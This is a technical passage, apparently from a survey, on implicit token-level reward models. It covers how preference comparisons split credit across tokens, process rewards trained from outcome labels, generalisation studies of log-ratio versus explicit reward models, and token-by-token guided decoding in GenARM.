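After a first B, the second token makes no difference to the reward. The log-ratio form gives both options a score of 0. The log-probability form gives each −0.693, the logarithm of one half, because two equally good options split the probability evenly. With a thousand equally good options, each would score −6.9. A low score in this form can therefore mean that the token is bad, or only that it had many good alternatives. This is a problem when comparing tokens at different positions, but not when comparing candidates for the same position.

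Real data cover almost none of the possible responses. Suppose that the toy data contain only comparisons of AA with BB, and that the annotators' choices imply a reward gap of 2. One model that fits these data gives A a probability of 0.881 as the first token and makes A and B equally likely as the second. Another makes A and B equally likely as the first token, then gives A a probability of 0.9 after A and 0.878 after B. Both models have a gap of 2 between AA and BB, so they have the same training loss. But when used to guide generation, the first model would steer only the first token, while the second would steer only the second token.

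Comparisons among all four responses would remove the ambiguity, because they give three independent reward differences for three free probabilities. Language data can't cover every response this way. HH-RLHF has 112,000 training examples, while a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 900 million two-token openings. The starting model and the way the network generalises therefore determine which of the many splits that fit the data is learned.

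### Values, Q-functions and advantages

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues interpret the split under full coverage in terms of reinforcement learning. The state $s$ is the prompt and the tokens so far, the action $a$ is the next token, and the new state $s'$ is $s$ with $a$ appended. Each token may receive a reward $r(s,a)$, and annotators compare the total rewards of responses.

The value $V(s)$ is the reward that the optimal policy can expect from state $s$ onwards, less the KL penalty for departing from the reference model. The Q-function gives the same quantity once the next token is chosen: $Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s')$. The advantage is the difference, $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, which measures how much choosing that token changes the prospects. Under the KL-regularised objective, the value and the optimal policy are

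$$V(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{(Q(s,a) - V(s))/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms in the second formula gives $\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, so the log-ratio score of a token is its advantage. Rafailov and colleagues include the reference model's log-probability in $Q$, which rearranges the terms without changing the result. The log-probability score is the advantage in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, a slightly different problem that has no reference model and rewards the policy for randomness.

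Annotators usually judge only the finished text, so a natural choice is to place the whole reward on the last token. The score of every earlier token is then only a change in value. For example, when a prompt asks for a dangerous recipe, nearly every continuation of "Sure" might supply the recipe and nearly every continuation of "Sorry" might refuse. An exact log-ratio score would penalize "Sure", while the dangerous instructions would score close to zero because the bad ending was already expected. Someone searching for low-scoring tokens would find "Sure" and could miss the harmful content.

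Xu and colleagues interpret the log-probability form of the reward as an advantage by assuming that annotators follow the regret preference model. A response's regret is the sum, over its tokens, of how far each choice fell short of the best available one, with later tokens possibly discounted. Under this model, the probability that an annotator chooses a response is proportional to the exponential of its negative regret. Xu and colleagues cite a proof that, under this assumption, a policy that solves their training problem recovers the optimal advantage for maximum-entropy reinforcement learning.

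For complete responses to one prompt, with no discounting, the regret assumption and the usual total-reward assumption predict the same choices. The intermediate values cancel, as they do in DPO, so the advantages of a response add up to its total reward minus $V(x)$, which is the same for both responses. The assumptions differ in their predictions only in other settings, such as comparisons of unfinished fragments, where regret depends on how promising each fragment is and total reward includes only the reward earned so far. Both ways of deriving the advantage also require the trained model to be the exact solution, which is not guaranteed with sparse data.

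### What comparisons cannot reveal

The same cancellation limits what anyone can learn about a single token's reward. Potential-based shaping, a technique from reinforcement learning, adds $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to each token's reward, where $s$ and $s'$ are the prefixes before and after the token. $\Phi$ can be any function that assigns a number to each prefix and zero to finished responses. Over a whole response, the intermediate values of $\Phi$ cancel, leaving $-\Phi(x)$, which depends only on the prompt $x$. The annotators' predicted choices and the optimal policy therefore stay the same.

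The potential terms do not cancel at a single token. The response AA, with a total reward of 2, might earn 0 for its first token and 2 for its second. Setting $\Phi(\text{A}) = 5$ and $\Phi(x) = 0$ changes these rewards to 5 and −3. Comparisons between complete responses cannot show which version is correct, or whether there is a correct version at all. The advantage is the same in both versions, however, because it depends only on the optimal policy and the reference model. Unlimited preference data would therefore determine how much a token changes a response's prospects, but not the token's own reward.

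These potential terms also appear in *REAR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a method that needs no preference training. It runs a frozen language model with and without a description of the user's tastes in the prompt, and combines the two log-probabilities of each token with weights $\lambda$ and $1 - \lambda$. In the paper's derivation, a token's reward equals this combination, up to a constant factor, plus potential terms that nobody can compute. When the method ranks complete responses to one prompt, only the prompt's potential remains, and it is the same for every candidate. The method also uses the score to choose between unfinished branches in a tree search, where a potential term for the last prefix remains and differs between branches.

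### Pictures of scored text

Rafailov et al. and Xu et al. both illustrate their token scores by colouring text. Rafailov et al. started with a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job interview, whose writer had asked for a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 and been offered 38,000. They then introduced two errors, changing the offer to 250,000 and the entry-level job to a "management position". Both errors stood out in the log-ratio scores of a DPO-trained Pythia 2.8B model, while the scores of the other tokens changed little. The second error stood out even though it followed the first, so the scores did not collapse once the text went wrong.

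Xu and colleagues used a reward model trained on harmlessness preferences to score the tokens in two answers to a question about dealing with people who disagree. "Respect" and "kind" scored high in the harmless answer, while "ignore" and "cruel" scored low in the harmful one, which recommends using "cruel words".

The second picture is weaker evidence because it colours tokens by their plain log-probabilities. An ordinary language model would probably also give "cruel" a low probability in advice about disagreements, so the low score might have been there before any preference training. Colouring the same sentence with the starting model's log-probabilities would show whether it was. The first picture uses the log-ratio, which subtracts the reference model's log-probability for each token, so rarity cannot explain the result as easily. But the planted errors were blatant, and Rafailov and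 colleagues describe their observations as qualitative. They print further examples in an appendix but do not count how often the scores identify an error or give a false alarm.

### Step rewards from right-or-wrong labels

In mathematics, a program can check a solution's final answer, and a reader can identify which step is wrong. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and training one normally requires a label for every step. Math-Shepherd labels steps automatically by sampling several continuations from each step and checking whether they reach the right answer. For a ten-step solution with eight continuations per step, it must generate 80 continuations.

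Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels*, dispense with the step labels. They define the reward of a complete solution as $r = \beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and train it on outcomes, either with DPO on pairs of right and wrong solutions or with a cross-entropy loss on single solutions:

$$L = -\,l \log \sigma(r) - (1 - l)\log\big(1 - \sigma(r)\big),$$

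where $l$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The implicit process reward of a step is then the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens.

They justify this with a proof about prefix sums. Let $q_t$ be $\beta$ times the sum of the log-ratios of the first $t$ tokens. Then

$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid y_{\le t}\big],$$

with the average taken over the reference model's continuations of the prefix. The proof works backwards from the end of the response. At the last token, $q_t$ equals $r$ by definition. One token earlier, averaging the next token's probability ratio over the reference model gives $\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a) = 1$, so the unknown next token drops out and only the ratio for the prefix remains. The same step applies at every earlier position.

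The argument uses only the fact that probabilities sum to one, so it holds for any two language models with the same vocabulary, as long as the reference model gives every token a positive probability, even if neither model has learned anything about mathematics. The theorem guarantees that prefix sums agree with the model's own reward for complete responses, but that reward may be wrong for the continuations in the average, nearly all of which are absent from the training data. The two toy models that fit the same comparison of AA with BB both satisfy the theorem, yet with a uniform reference model and $\beta = 1$, one gives the prefix A a value of 0.57 and the other gives it 0.

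The constant $\beta$ also affects what $q_t$ measures. Yuan and colleagues prove that $q_t$ lies between the average and the highest reward of the continuations, approaching the average for large $\beta$ and the highest for small $\beta$. They use $\beta = 0.05$. If right answers earn 6 more than wrong ones, a step that cuts the share of successful continuations from 100% to 10% lowers the exact $q_t$ by only 0.12, while a step that leaves no successful continuation lowers it by 6. At this setting, the exact score is therefore close to a test of whether success is still possible.

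The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two rewards, but the cross-entropy loss also depends on their level, which the log-ratio form restricts. If half of the reference model's solutions are right, $\pi_\theta$ can at most double the total probability of the right ones. The average reward of right solutions is then at most $0.05 \times \log 2 \approx 0.035$, which corresponds to a predicted 51% chance of being right. The model can exceed this limit on the solutions in its training set, but not on average over new ones. It can still rank solutions well by giving the wrong ones strongly negative rewards.

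In practice the method did well at choosing solutions. Yuan and colleagues trained on 33,000 mathematical problems with eight solutions each, and tested on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Three language models, with an average accuracy of 39.1% when they answered once, generated 4, 16 or 64 solutions per problem. The reward model then selected the solution whose worst step had the highest score. Averaged over all nine settings, accuracy was:

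| Source of the step scores | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Log-ratio, trained with DPO | 50.4 |
| Log-ratio, trained with cross-entropy | 48.4 |
| Best of six existing reward models | 49.1 |
| Math-Shepherd, retrained on the same problems | 47.8 |
| AutoPSV, another automatic labelling method, retrained likewise | 45.7 |
| Log-probabilities of the starting model, with no reward training | 45.8 |

Math-Shepherd took 38.8 times as much computation as the cross-entropy version for data collection and training. The log-probability form, which trains and scores without a reference model, gave about 50.3%, so dropping the reference model did not hurt performance here. Further training on Math-Shepherd's step labels did not help, although Yuan and colleagues warn that those labels are noisy.

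The last row of the table shows that the log-probabilities of the starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, alone achieved more than half of the gain over answering once. That model had already been through general preference training. The test checks only whether step scores help to pick a good solution, which they can do even when they attribute an error to the wrong step.

In *AgentRM*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) found a clearer disadvantage to training rewards without step labels on tasks that require a series of actions, such as shopping on a website or playing a text game. They compared log-ratio rewards trained on final outcomes with explicit rewards trained on step values from a tree search. Without a reward model, the model's average score over nine tasks was 52.7. Choosing the best of five attempts raised it to 54.7 with the log-ratio rewards and to 61.5 with the explicit ones.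 On Sciworld, a set of simulated science experiments and one of the three tasks used in training, selecting with the log-ratio rewards lowered the score from 48.5 to 35.4.

### Training on prefixes

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* that implicit process rewards are trained in one way and used in another. The training loss constrains only the total log-ratio over the whole sequence, but users apply the log-ratio to prefixes and steps. Many ways of dividing the total fit the labels equally well, and the one that training finds may reflect formatting or other accidental features of successful solutions. To address this, Gao and colleagues keep the log-ratio but change what it has to predict.

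Their model, the Implicit Prefix-Value Reward Model (IPVRM), computes a score for every prefix of a solution, dividing by the length so that long prefixes do not get extreme values:

$$\bar v_t = \frac{\beta}{t}\sum_{i \le t} \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}.$$

The loss pushes $\bar v_t$ above a margin $m$ at every position of a correct solution and below $-m$ at every position of an incorrect one. The score of a step is still the sum of its log-ratios. That sum is now the change in a quantity that training has constrained at both the start and end of the step.

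This labels each prefix with the outcome of the whole solution, so an early mistake counts as good whenever the solution later recovers. Gao and colleagues accept this noise and interpret the label as one sample of what happens after the prefix, not as a judgment of the steps within it. With enough samples and no margin, $\sigma(\bar v_t)$ would estimate the probability that the model that wrote the solutions finishes correctly from that point. With the margin of 5 that they use, it no longer estimates this probability, but it separates right and wrong solutions better.

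They tested step accuracy directly with ProcessBench, which asks a model to locate errors in written solutions to mathematical problems. The scores are F1 values averaged over four sets of problems, with 100 as a perfect result:

| Starting model | DPO log-ratio | Outcome-label log-ratio | IPVRM | Q-RM | EndoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 27.8 | 25.4 | 39.1 | 38.2 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 42.2 | 45.6 | 45.3 | 30.8 |
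| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.5 | 27.9 | 34.0 | 27.3 | 30.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.9 | 30.0 | 38.3 | 37.7 | 28.8 |

The outcome-label log-ratio is the cross-entropy method of Yuan and colleagues. Q-RM is an explicit token-level reward model trained on pairs, and EndoRM takes its scores from the fine-tuned starting model without any reward training. With the two smallest models, EndoRM located errors better than either log-ratio trained on whole solutions. Reward training had made those log-ratios useful for choosing between complete solutions but not good at finding mistakes. With the 8-billion-parameter model, both log-ratios were far ahead of EndoRM and only about three points behind IPVRM, so the objection is much weaker for that model.

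Unfamiliar formatting may also contribute to the low scores, alongside poor credit assignment. The reward models were trained on solutions whose steps are marked with tags such as ASSESS and VERIFY, and ProcessBench solutions are formatted differently. Formatting cannot explain the whole gap, because the format also changed for Q-RM, which still did better than the sequence-trained log-ratios in three of the four cases. A test on solutions in the training format would separate the two causes.

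Two further results fit the advantage reading. With Qwen3-0.6B, IPVRM's F1 was 39.1 when Gao and colleagues scored each step by its own log-ratios, and 32.1 when they used the running total up to the end of the step. A drop in value is a better sign of a mistake than a low value, which can carry over from earlier mistakes. Giving early prefixes more weight in the loss raised F1 to 40.1 but made the model worse at selecting complete solutions, and giving late prefixes more weight had the opposite effects.

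Gao and colleagues then used the token scores as extra rewards in reinforcement learning. Accurate scores should help a model learn more than it would from the final outcome alone. Scores from a DPO-trained log-ratio raised average accuracy on mathematical benchmarks for two of the four starting models and lowered it for the other two. IPVRM's scores raised it for all four, by 0.1 to 2.8 percentage points.

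One experiment with Qwen3-0.6B and IPVRM stopped solutions to MATH-500 problems at random points, took the five most likely next tokens, and completed the solution once from each. Across 2,500 branches, the correlation between the single token's score and the correctness of the final answer was 0.02. The size of the prefix value, ignoring its sign, predicted correctness moderately well, with an AUC of 0.64 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

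With 2,500 branches, a correlation of 0.02 is indistinguishable from zero, but perfect token scores might not have had a higher correlation. The model solves about a third of these problems, so the outcome of one completion has a standard deviation of about 0.47. If the choice of one token typically changes the chance of success by one percentage point, even the true effect would have a correlation of only about 0.02 with that outcome. Measuring the chance of success with a standard error of one percentage point would take about 2,200 completions per candidate token.

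## How well these models rank unfamiliar responses

A reward model's ranking of complete responses is easier to test than its scores for single tokens. Researchers use pairs of responses that the model did not train on. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred response the higher reward, and random guessing would give 50%.

The same test allows a close comparison with the ordinary response-level reward model, which this literature calls an explicit reward model. The two kinds can share a starting model, training pairs and loss, and then differ only in how they compute the reward. An explicit model uses an added linear layer, while an implicit model uses the probabilities of the response's own tokens. Although this difference is small, implicit models have often been less accurate on unfamiliar data.

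### Accuracy on data from other sources

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic comparison of implicit and explicit reward models in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. Their implicit models used the log-ratio form and were trained with DPO. They trained both kinds from three instruction-tuned models, each time on one of three datasets: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback (where GPT-4 chose the better response) or Chatbot Arena conversations (where users chose). They tuned the training settings separately for each kind. They then tested each model on new pairs from its own dataset and on five other datasets, including summaries of Reddit posts and answers written with the help of web searches.

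Averaged over the three training datasets, accuracy (%) was:

| Starting model | Same dataset, explicit | Same dataset, log-ratio | Other datasets, explicit | Other datasets, log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 74.5 | 73.4 | 64.0 | 60.3 |
| Gemma-7B | 77.8 | 78.8 | 67.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 77.6 | 77.8 | 67.3 | 64.1 |

The explicit model won only 52% of the comparisons on new pairs from the training dataset, but more than 90% on the other datasets. A log-ratio model could do well on familiar data and still fall behind on other datasets. For example, the one based on Gemma-7B and trained on HH-RLHF beat the explicit model by 3.6 points on that dataset but lost by 2.0 on the others.

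Two further tests, both with Gemma-2B, changed the prompts and the responses separately. To change the prompts, the models were trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. To change the responses, the second test kept the UltraFeedback prompts but used new answers written by LLaMA3-8B models. The log-ratio model did worse on both tests. Over all five settings, it lost 3% accuracy on average and 7% at most.

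Some Gemma-2B results were exceptions. When the model was trained on Chatbot Arena, the log-ratio form was about one point more accurate than the explicit model on UltraFeedback and on Nectar, another chat dataset. When it was trained on HH-RLHF, the log-ratio form was five points less accurate on Nectar.

When a reward model chooses training data, a few points less accuracy can noticeably weaken the model trained on that data. Lin, Seto and colleagues had a DPO-trained Gemma-2B write eight responses to each prompt, used a reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained Gemma on those pairs with DPO again. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, was 10.1% before this extra training. After two rounds, it rose to 13.9% with the explicit reward model and 11.1% with the log-ratio one.

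### Why the wording matters

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the gap to the words in a response. They calculate how one training step on a preference pair changes the reward of a response outside the pair. They freeze the network's internal representations and train only its last layer to keep the calculation tractable.

For an explicit model, the change in reward is

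$$\Delta r(\bar x, \bar y) = \eta\, g\, \big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l} \big\rangle.$$

Here $h$ is the vector that represents a prompt and response inside the network, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $g$ is the positive weight $\sigma(-u)$ from the training loss. The reward of the new response $\bar y$ rises if its vector is more closely aligned with that of the preferred response than with that of the rejected one. The words affect this change only through their vectors, and language models tend to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings.

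In an implicit model, the last layer has a separate set of weights for each token in the vocabulary. Suppose a prompt asks whether the model agrees with some statement and has four possible one-token answers. In the only training pair, an annotator preferred "yes" to "no". Training raises the logit of "yes", lowers that of "no" by the same amount, and leaves the other two unchanged. The table shows the result if the logits of "yes" and "no" each move by 2 and $\beta = 1$. For the explicit model, suppose the network represents the four answers by 1, −1, 0.8 and −0.9 on a scale of agreement, and the trained layer multiplies this number by 2.

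| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | Log-ratio reward | Explicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.40 | 0.897 | 0.81 | 2.0 |
| no | 0.30 | 0.012 | −3.19 | −2.0 |
| certainly | 0.20 | 0.061 | −1.19 | 1.6 |
| nope | 0.10 | 0.030 | −1.19 | −1.8 |

"Certainly" means the same as "yes", but its log-ratio reward has fallen because raising the probability of "yes" lowered the probability of "Certainly". The reward for "Nope" has fallen by the same amount, so the log-ratio model doesn't rank either response above the other. The explicit model correctly ranks "Certainly" higher, even though neither response was in its training data.

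Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token responses and frozen representations, a log-ratio model's accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens stays at 50% however long training continues. They also prove that an explicit model eventually ranks correctly every pair that the maximum-margin separator ranks correctly. This separator is the linear rule that divides the training pairs by the widest gap.

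The proof also covers the log-probability form, but the conclusion is different. Training still doesn't change the logits of unseen tokens, so they keep the order they had in the starting model. In the example, "certainly" gets a higher reward than "nope" only because it was already twice as probable in the starting model and remains so after training.

In longer responses, every token of the new response interacts with every token of the training responses. For a token $a$ in the new response and a token $b$ in the preferred one, the contribution to the change in reward is the similarity of their contexts multiplied by

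$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[a = b] - p(a \mid \text{context of } b) - p(b \mid \text{context of } a) + \sum_v p(v \mid \text{context of } a)\, p(v \mid \text{context of } b).$$

$\rho$ is positive when the two tokens are the same and tends to be negative when they differ but each would have been likely in the other's place, as with synonyms. In the example, $\rho$ for "certainly" and "yes" is 0 − 0.2 − 0.4 + 0.3 = −0.3. A training step can therefore lower the reward of a paraphrase of the preferred response and raise the reward of a paraphrase of the rejected one.

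### Tests with reworded responses

All the weights change in real training, so experiments are needed to check whether the theory still holds. Razin and colleagues first used prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement, 80 for training and 40 for testing. The preferred responses expressed agreement, for example "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected ones disagreed, for example "My judgement: no". They trained reward models from four small language models, then tested them on paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope".

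The explicit and log-ratio models both ranked the original responses perfectly. On the paraphrases, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the log-ratio models scored about 2% because they got the order backwards nearly every time.

The paraphrases' first words may have contributed to such an extreme result. Both paraphrased agreements begin with "My", as do two of the four rejected training responses. Training lowers the probability of "My" as a first word, which directly lowers the reward of the paraphrased agreements. The paraphrased disagreements begin with "I", which no training response does. The model is still ranking responses by their wording, but paraphrases with a different first word might have brought its accuracy closer to 50%.

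A larger experiment used six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues trained reward models on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback or 1,000 from RewardMATH, a set of mathematical solutions, and tested all of them on the same seven sets of 200 pairs. GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated the responses in three of these sets. Accuracy (%), averaged over the six language models, was:

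| Test set | Trained on UltraFeedback: explicit | Trained on UltraFeedback: log-ratio | Trained on RewardMATH: explicit | Trained on RewardMATH: log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
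| RewardBench, mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 74.0 |

The mathematics row on the right is the most striking evidence for the theory. RewardMATH and the RewardBench set both contain mathematical solutions. The explicit models lost no accuracy going from one set to the other, but the log-ratio models fell from 97% to chance.

The chat results support the theory less clearly. Among models trained on UltraFeedback, paraphrasing lowered accuracy by 6.5 points for the explicit models and 6.7 for the log-ratio models, and translation lowered it more for the explicit models. The log-ratio models were less accurate on reworded text mainly because they were already ten points behind on the original test set. Razin and colleagues attribute that gap to wording too, since new examples resemble the training examples in meaning but use different words.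 This is plausible, but the paraphrase test does little to confirm it.

The log-ratio models were more accurate on code, and on RewardBench mathematics after training on chat data. Razin and colleagues leave the reason to future work. The advantage may also depend on the training set-up, because Lin, Seto and colleagues found the opposite for Gemma-2B trained on UltraFeedback. Their explicit model scored 83.0% on the reasoning part of RewardBench (mathematics and code), while their log-ratio model scored 71.7%.

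The amount of training data could explain some of the disagreement. Lin, Seto and colleagues trained on about 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs, with one pass over the data for the explicit models and two for the log-ratio models. Razin and colleagues made five passes over 2,000 pairs. The fewer examples a model is trained on, the more unfamiliar wording any test will contain, even one drawn from the same dataset. This would fit the ten-point gap on UltraFeedback in the smaller study and the gap of at most three points in the larger one. Published autoregressive reward models have mostly trained on 10,000 pairs or more, so the ten-point gap probably overstates their disadvantage.

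### Other explanations

An implicit model can learn to recognise correct responses without learning to write them. Razin and colleagues showed this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. They trained models from Pythia-1B on 1,000 graphs with ten points each. The implicit (log-ratio) model never wrote a valid route when asked to, but on new graphs it told valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, against 98.0% for the explicit model. This counts against some researchers' suggestion that implicit models rank badly because they have to learn to write good answers, since raising a response's reward means raising its probability, while explicit models only have to recognise them.

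A log-ratio reward makes this possible because it measures only the change in a response's probability. If training raises the probability of a correct answer from one in a trillion to one in a billion, its reward goes up, but the model will still almost never generate it. Razin and colleagues prove that a log-ratio model can separate correct from incorrect responses by a reward gap of $\delta$ while raising the total probability of correct ones by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.01$, the value in their experiments, a gap of 0.01 is possible with an increase of at most 2.7 times. For a gap of 1, the limit is $e^{100}$, which is too large to be informative, so the experiment is stronger evidence than the theorem.

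The objection is stronger against the log-probability form than against the log-ratio form. Without a reference model, a correct response gets a higher reward than a wrong one only if it is more probable. A model that ranked all possible responses perfectly would therefore have a correct answer as its most probable response, which need not be true of a log-ratio model. Random sampling might still rarely produce that answer, because there are so many wrong ones. Ranking the few pairs in a test set correctly is a much weaker requirement than ranking all possible responses.

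Razin and colleagues also tested whether two technical differences explained the gap between implicit and explicit reward models, using models trained on UltraFeedback from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An implicit reward depends on the network's internal state at every token, whereas an explicit one normally uses only the final state, so they trained an explicit model on the average of all the states. They also trained an implicit model without a reference model, which makes the reward a log-probability instead of a log-ratio. The gap remained in both cases. Like the log-ratio model, the log-probability model was less accurate than the explicit ones on reworded text, and did as well or better on mathematics and code.

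That directly tests the form Xu and colleagues use, though with only one starting model and one training dataset. The theory gives a reason to expect the same result elsewhere. The reference model is fixed, so it does not affect the reward's gradient, and the formula with $\rho$ applies to both forms. The two forms still differ in their starting rewards, which are all zero only in the log-ratio form.

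A token probability can be a good reward if the token is not part of the response being scored. Razin and colleagues trained a third kind of model, which reads a response followed by a question such as "Is the answer correct?" and uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward. Its accuracy was 66.7% on the paraphrased UltraFeedback responses, close to that of the explicit models, and 91.8% on RewardBench mathematics after training on RewardMATH. The weakness therefore seems to come from basing the reward on the probabilities of the response's own tokens, which guided decoding requires.

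### Ranking responses and guiding generation

A reward model that ranks responses has to score whatever wording it receives, but during guided decoding it can steer the base model towards familiar wording. In the example with four answers, the log-ratio model could not distinguish "certainly" from "nope". That failure hardly matters if the base model is reasonably likely to generate "yes".

If the base model starts with the probabilities in the table, 60% of its responses agree. Multiplying each probability by the exponential of the log-ratio reward and rescaling raises agreement to 96%, and the explicit rewards would raise it to 99%. If the base model instead gives "yes" and "no" probabilities of 2% each, and "certainly" and "nope" 48% each, the log-ratio rewards raise agreement only from 50% to 57%, while the explicit rewards raise it to 97%. If real models behave the same way, guidance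 should work best when the base model's usual wording resembles the responses in the preference data.

The comparison favors the explicit model because these answers are only one token long. For longer answers, an explicit model trained on complete responses cannot reliably score a candidate token. A model that ranks complete responses less accurately but scores every token could therefore guide generation better. Razin and colleagues also caution that accuracy is not the only thing that determines how useful a reward model is.

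Gao and colleagues also tested ranking, using log-ratio models trained from Qwen3-0.6B to choose among complete solutions to mathematical problems. The accuracy of the chosen solutions was 25.1% with DPO training, 26.3% with training on right-or-wrong labels and 28.1% with training on prefixes. Training on prefixes had raised the F1 score for locating errors by more than 11 points, but it improved ranking only modestly. Finding a mistake in a finished solution is also easier than choosing the next token of an unfinished one, because the scores must then distinguish between unwritten continuations.

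## Using the scores to choose the next token

To choose a token, GenARM multiplies the base model's probability for each candidate by a power of the reward model's probability. It does not look ahead, so the token scores are its only information about what may follow. This makes the rule simple and fast, but choosing tokens this way does not in general give the best distribution over complete responses.

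### One decoding step

At each step, the base model and the reward model both process the prompt and the text so far, and each outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Xu and colleagues combine the two sets of probabilities as

$$\tilde\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\;\pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{1/\beta}}{Z_t(x, y_{<t})},$$

where $Z_t$ is the sum of the numerator over the whole vocabulary. The software then draws the next token from the combined probabilities. One pass through each model scores every candidate, whereas ARGS has to evaluate its reward model separately for each one.

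The exponent $1/\beta$ is the guidance strength. Suppose that a response can begin with only three tokens, and that the two models disagree about them:

| Token | Base model | Reward model | Combined, $1/\beta = 0.5$ | Combined, $1/\beta = 1$ | Combined, $1/\beta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Sorry | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Well | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

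The reward model gives "Sorry" six times the probability of "Sure", so guidance multiplies the odds of "Sorry" against "Sure" by $6^{1/\beta}$, which is about 2.4, 6 or 36 at strengths ($1/\beta$) of 0.5, 1 and 2. At a strength of zero, guidance has no effect. At very high strengths, the token with the highest reward is nearly always chosen, unless the base model gives it a probability of zero. Xu and colleagues use a strength of 1 in their main test. A user can change the strength for each response without retraining anything, and later methods learn the strength from data.

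The rule also changes the text when the reward model has learned no preferences. In the main test, the reward model started as a copy of LLaMA-7B-SFT, which was also the base model. Before preference training, the product at $\beta = 1$ would therefore be the base model's probabilities squared and rescaled. If there were only two possible tokens and one had a 90% chance, its chance would rise to 98.8%. This is the same as sampling the base model at a temperature of 0.5, where temperature $T$ means raising each probability to the power $1/T$ before rescaling.

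Preference training changes $\pi_r$, but some of this sharpening probably remains, so guided text may be more predictable for reasons unrelated to people's preferences. Sampling the base model alone at a lower temperature would show how much of GenARM's effect comes from sharpening. The log-ratio form avoids this problem because, before preference training, the model and its reference assign the same probability to every token, so their ratio is 1.

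Multiplying the probabilities only makes sense if both models use the same vocabulary. If one model has "unhappy" as a single token and the other splits it into "un" and "happy", the second model's list contains no probability for "unhappy". *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this requirement as a practical limit on methods that combine models token by token. The rule also requires the base model's full list of probabilities, which is unavailable if a company provides access only to the generated text.

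### Why the rule is not optimal for complete responses

The KL-regularised objective applies to complete responses. When the reward is $\log \pi_r(y \mid x)$, its solution is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,\pi_r(y \mid x)^{1/\beta}.$$

Xu and colleagues apply this formula's multiplication to each token, following earlier methods for combining language models. The original formula divides the product for every response to a prompt by the same number, $Z(x)$, but the token-by-token version divides by a new $Z_t$ at each step, which depends on the tokens chosen so far.

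The next-token probabilities of $\pi^*$ contain a factor that the token rule omits:

$$\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\;\pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{1/\beta}\; F(x, y_{\le t}).$$

Here $F$ is the average of $\pi_r(\text{rest of the response})^{1/\beta}$ over the ways the base model might continue after $y_t$. $F$ is large when the base model's likely continuations are also probable under the reward model.

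The toy example with rewards of 2, 1, 0 and 0 for AA, AB, BA and BB shows the effect. The reward model gives A a probability of 0.835 as the first token, and 0.731 as the second token after an A. Suppose the base model makes A and B equally likely as the first token. After an A, it gives A a probability of only 0.1 and B a probability of 0.9. After a B, it makes them equally likely again. With $\beta = 1$, the results are:

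| Response | Base model | Token rule | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.050 | 0.194 | 0.177 |
| AB | 0.450 | 0.641 | 0.585 |
| BA | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.119 |
| BB | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.119 |

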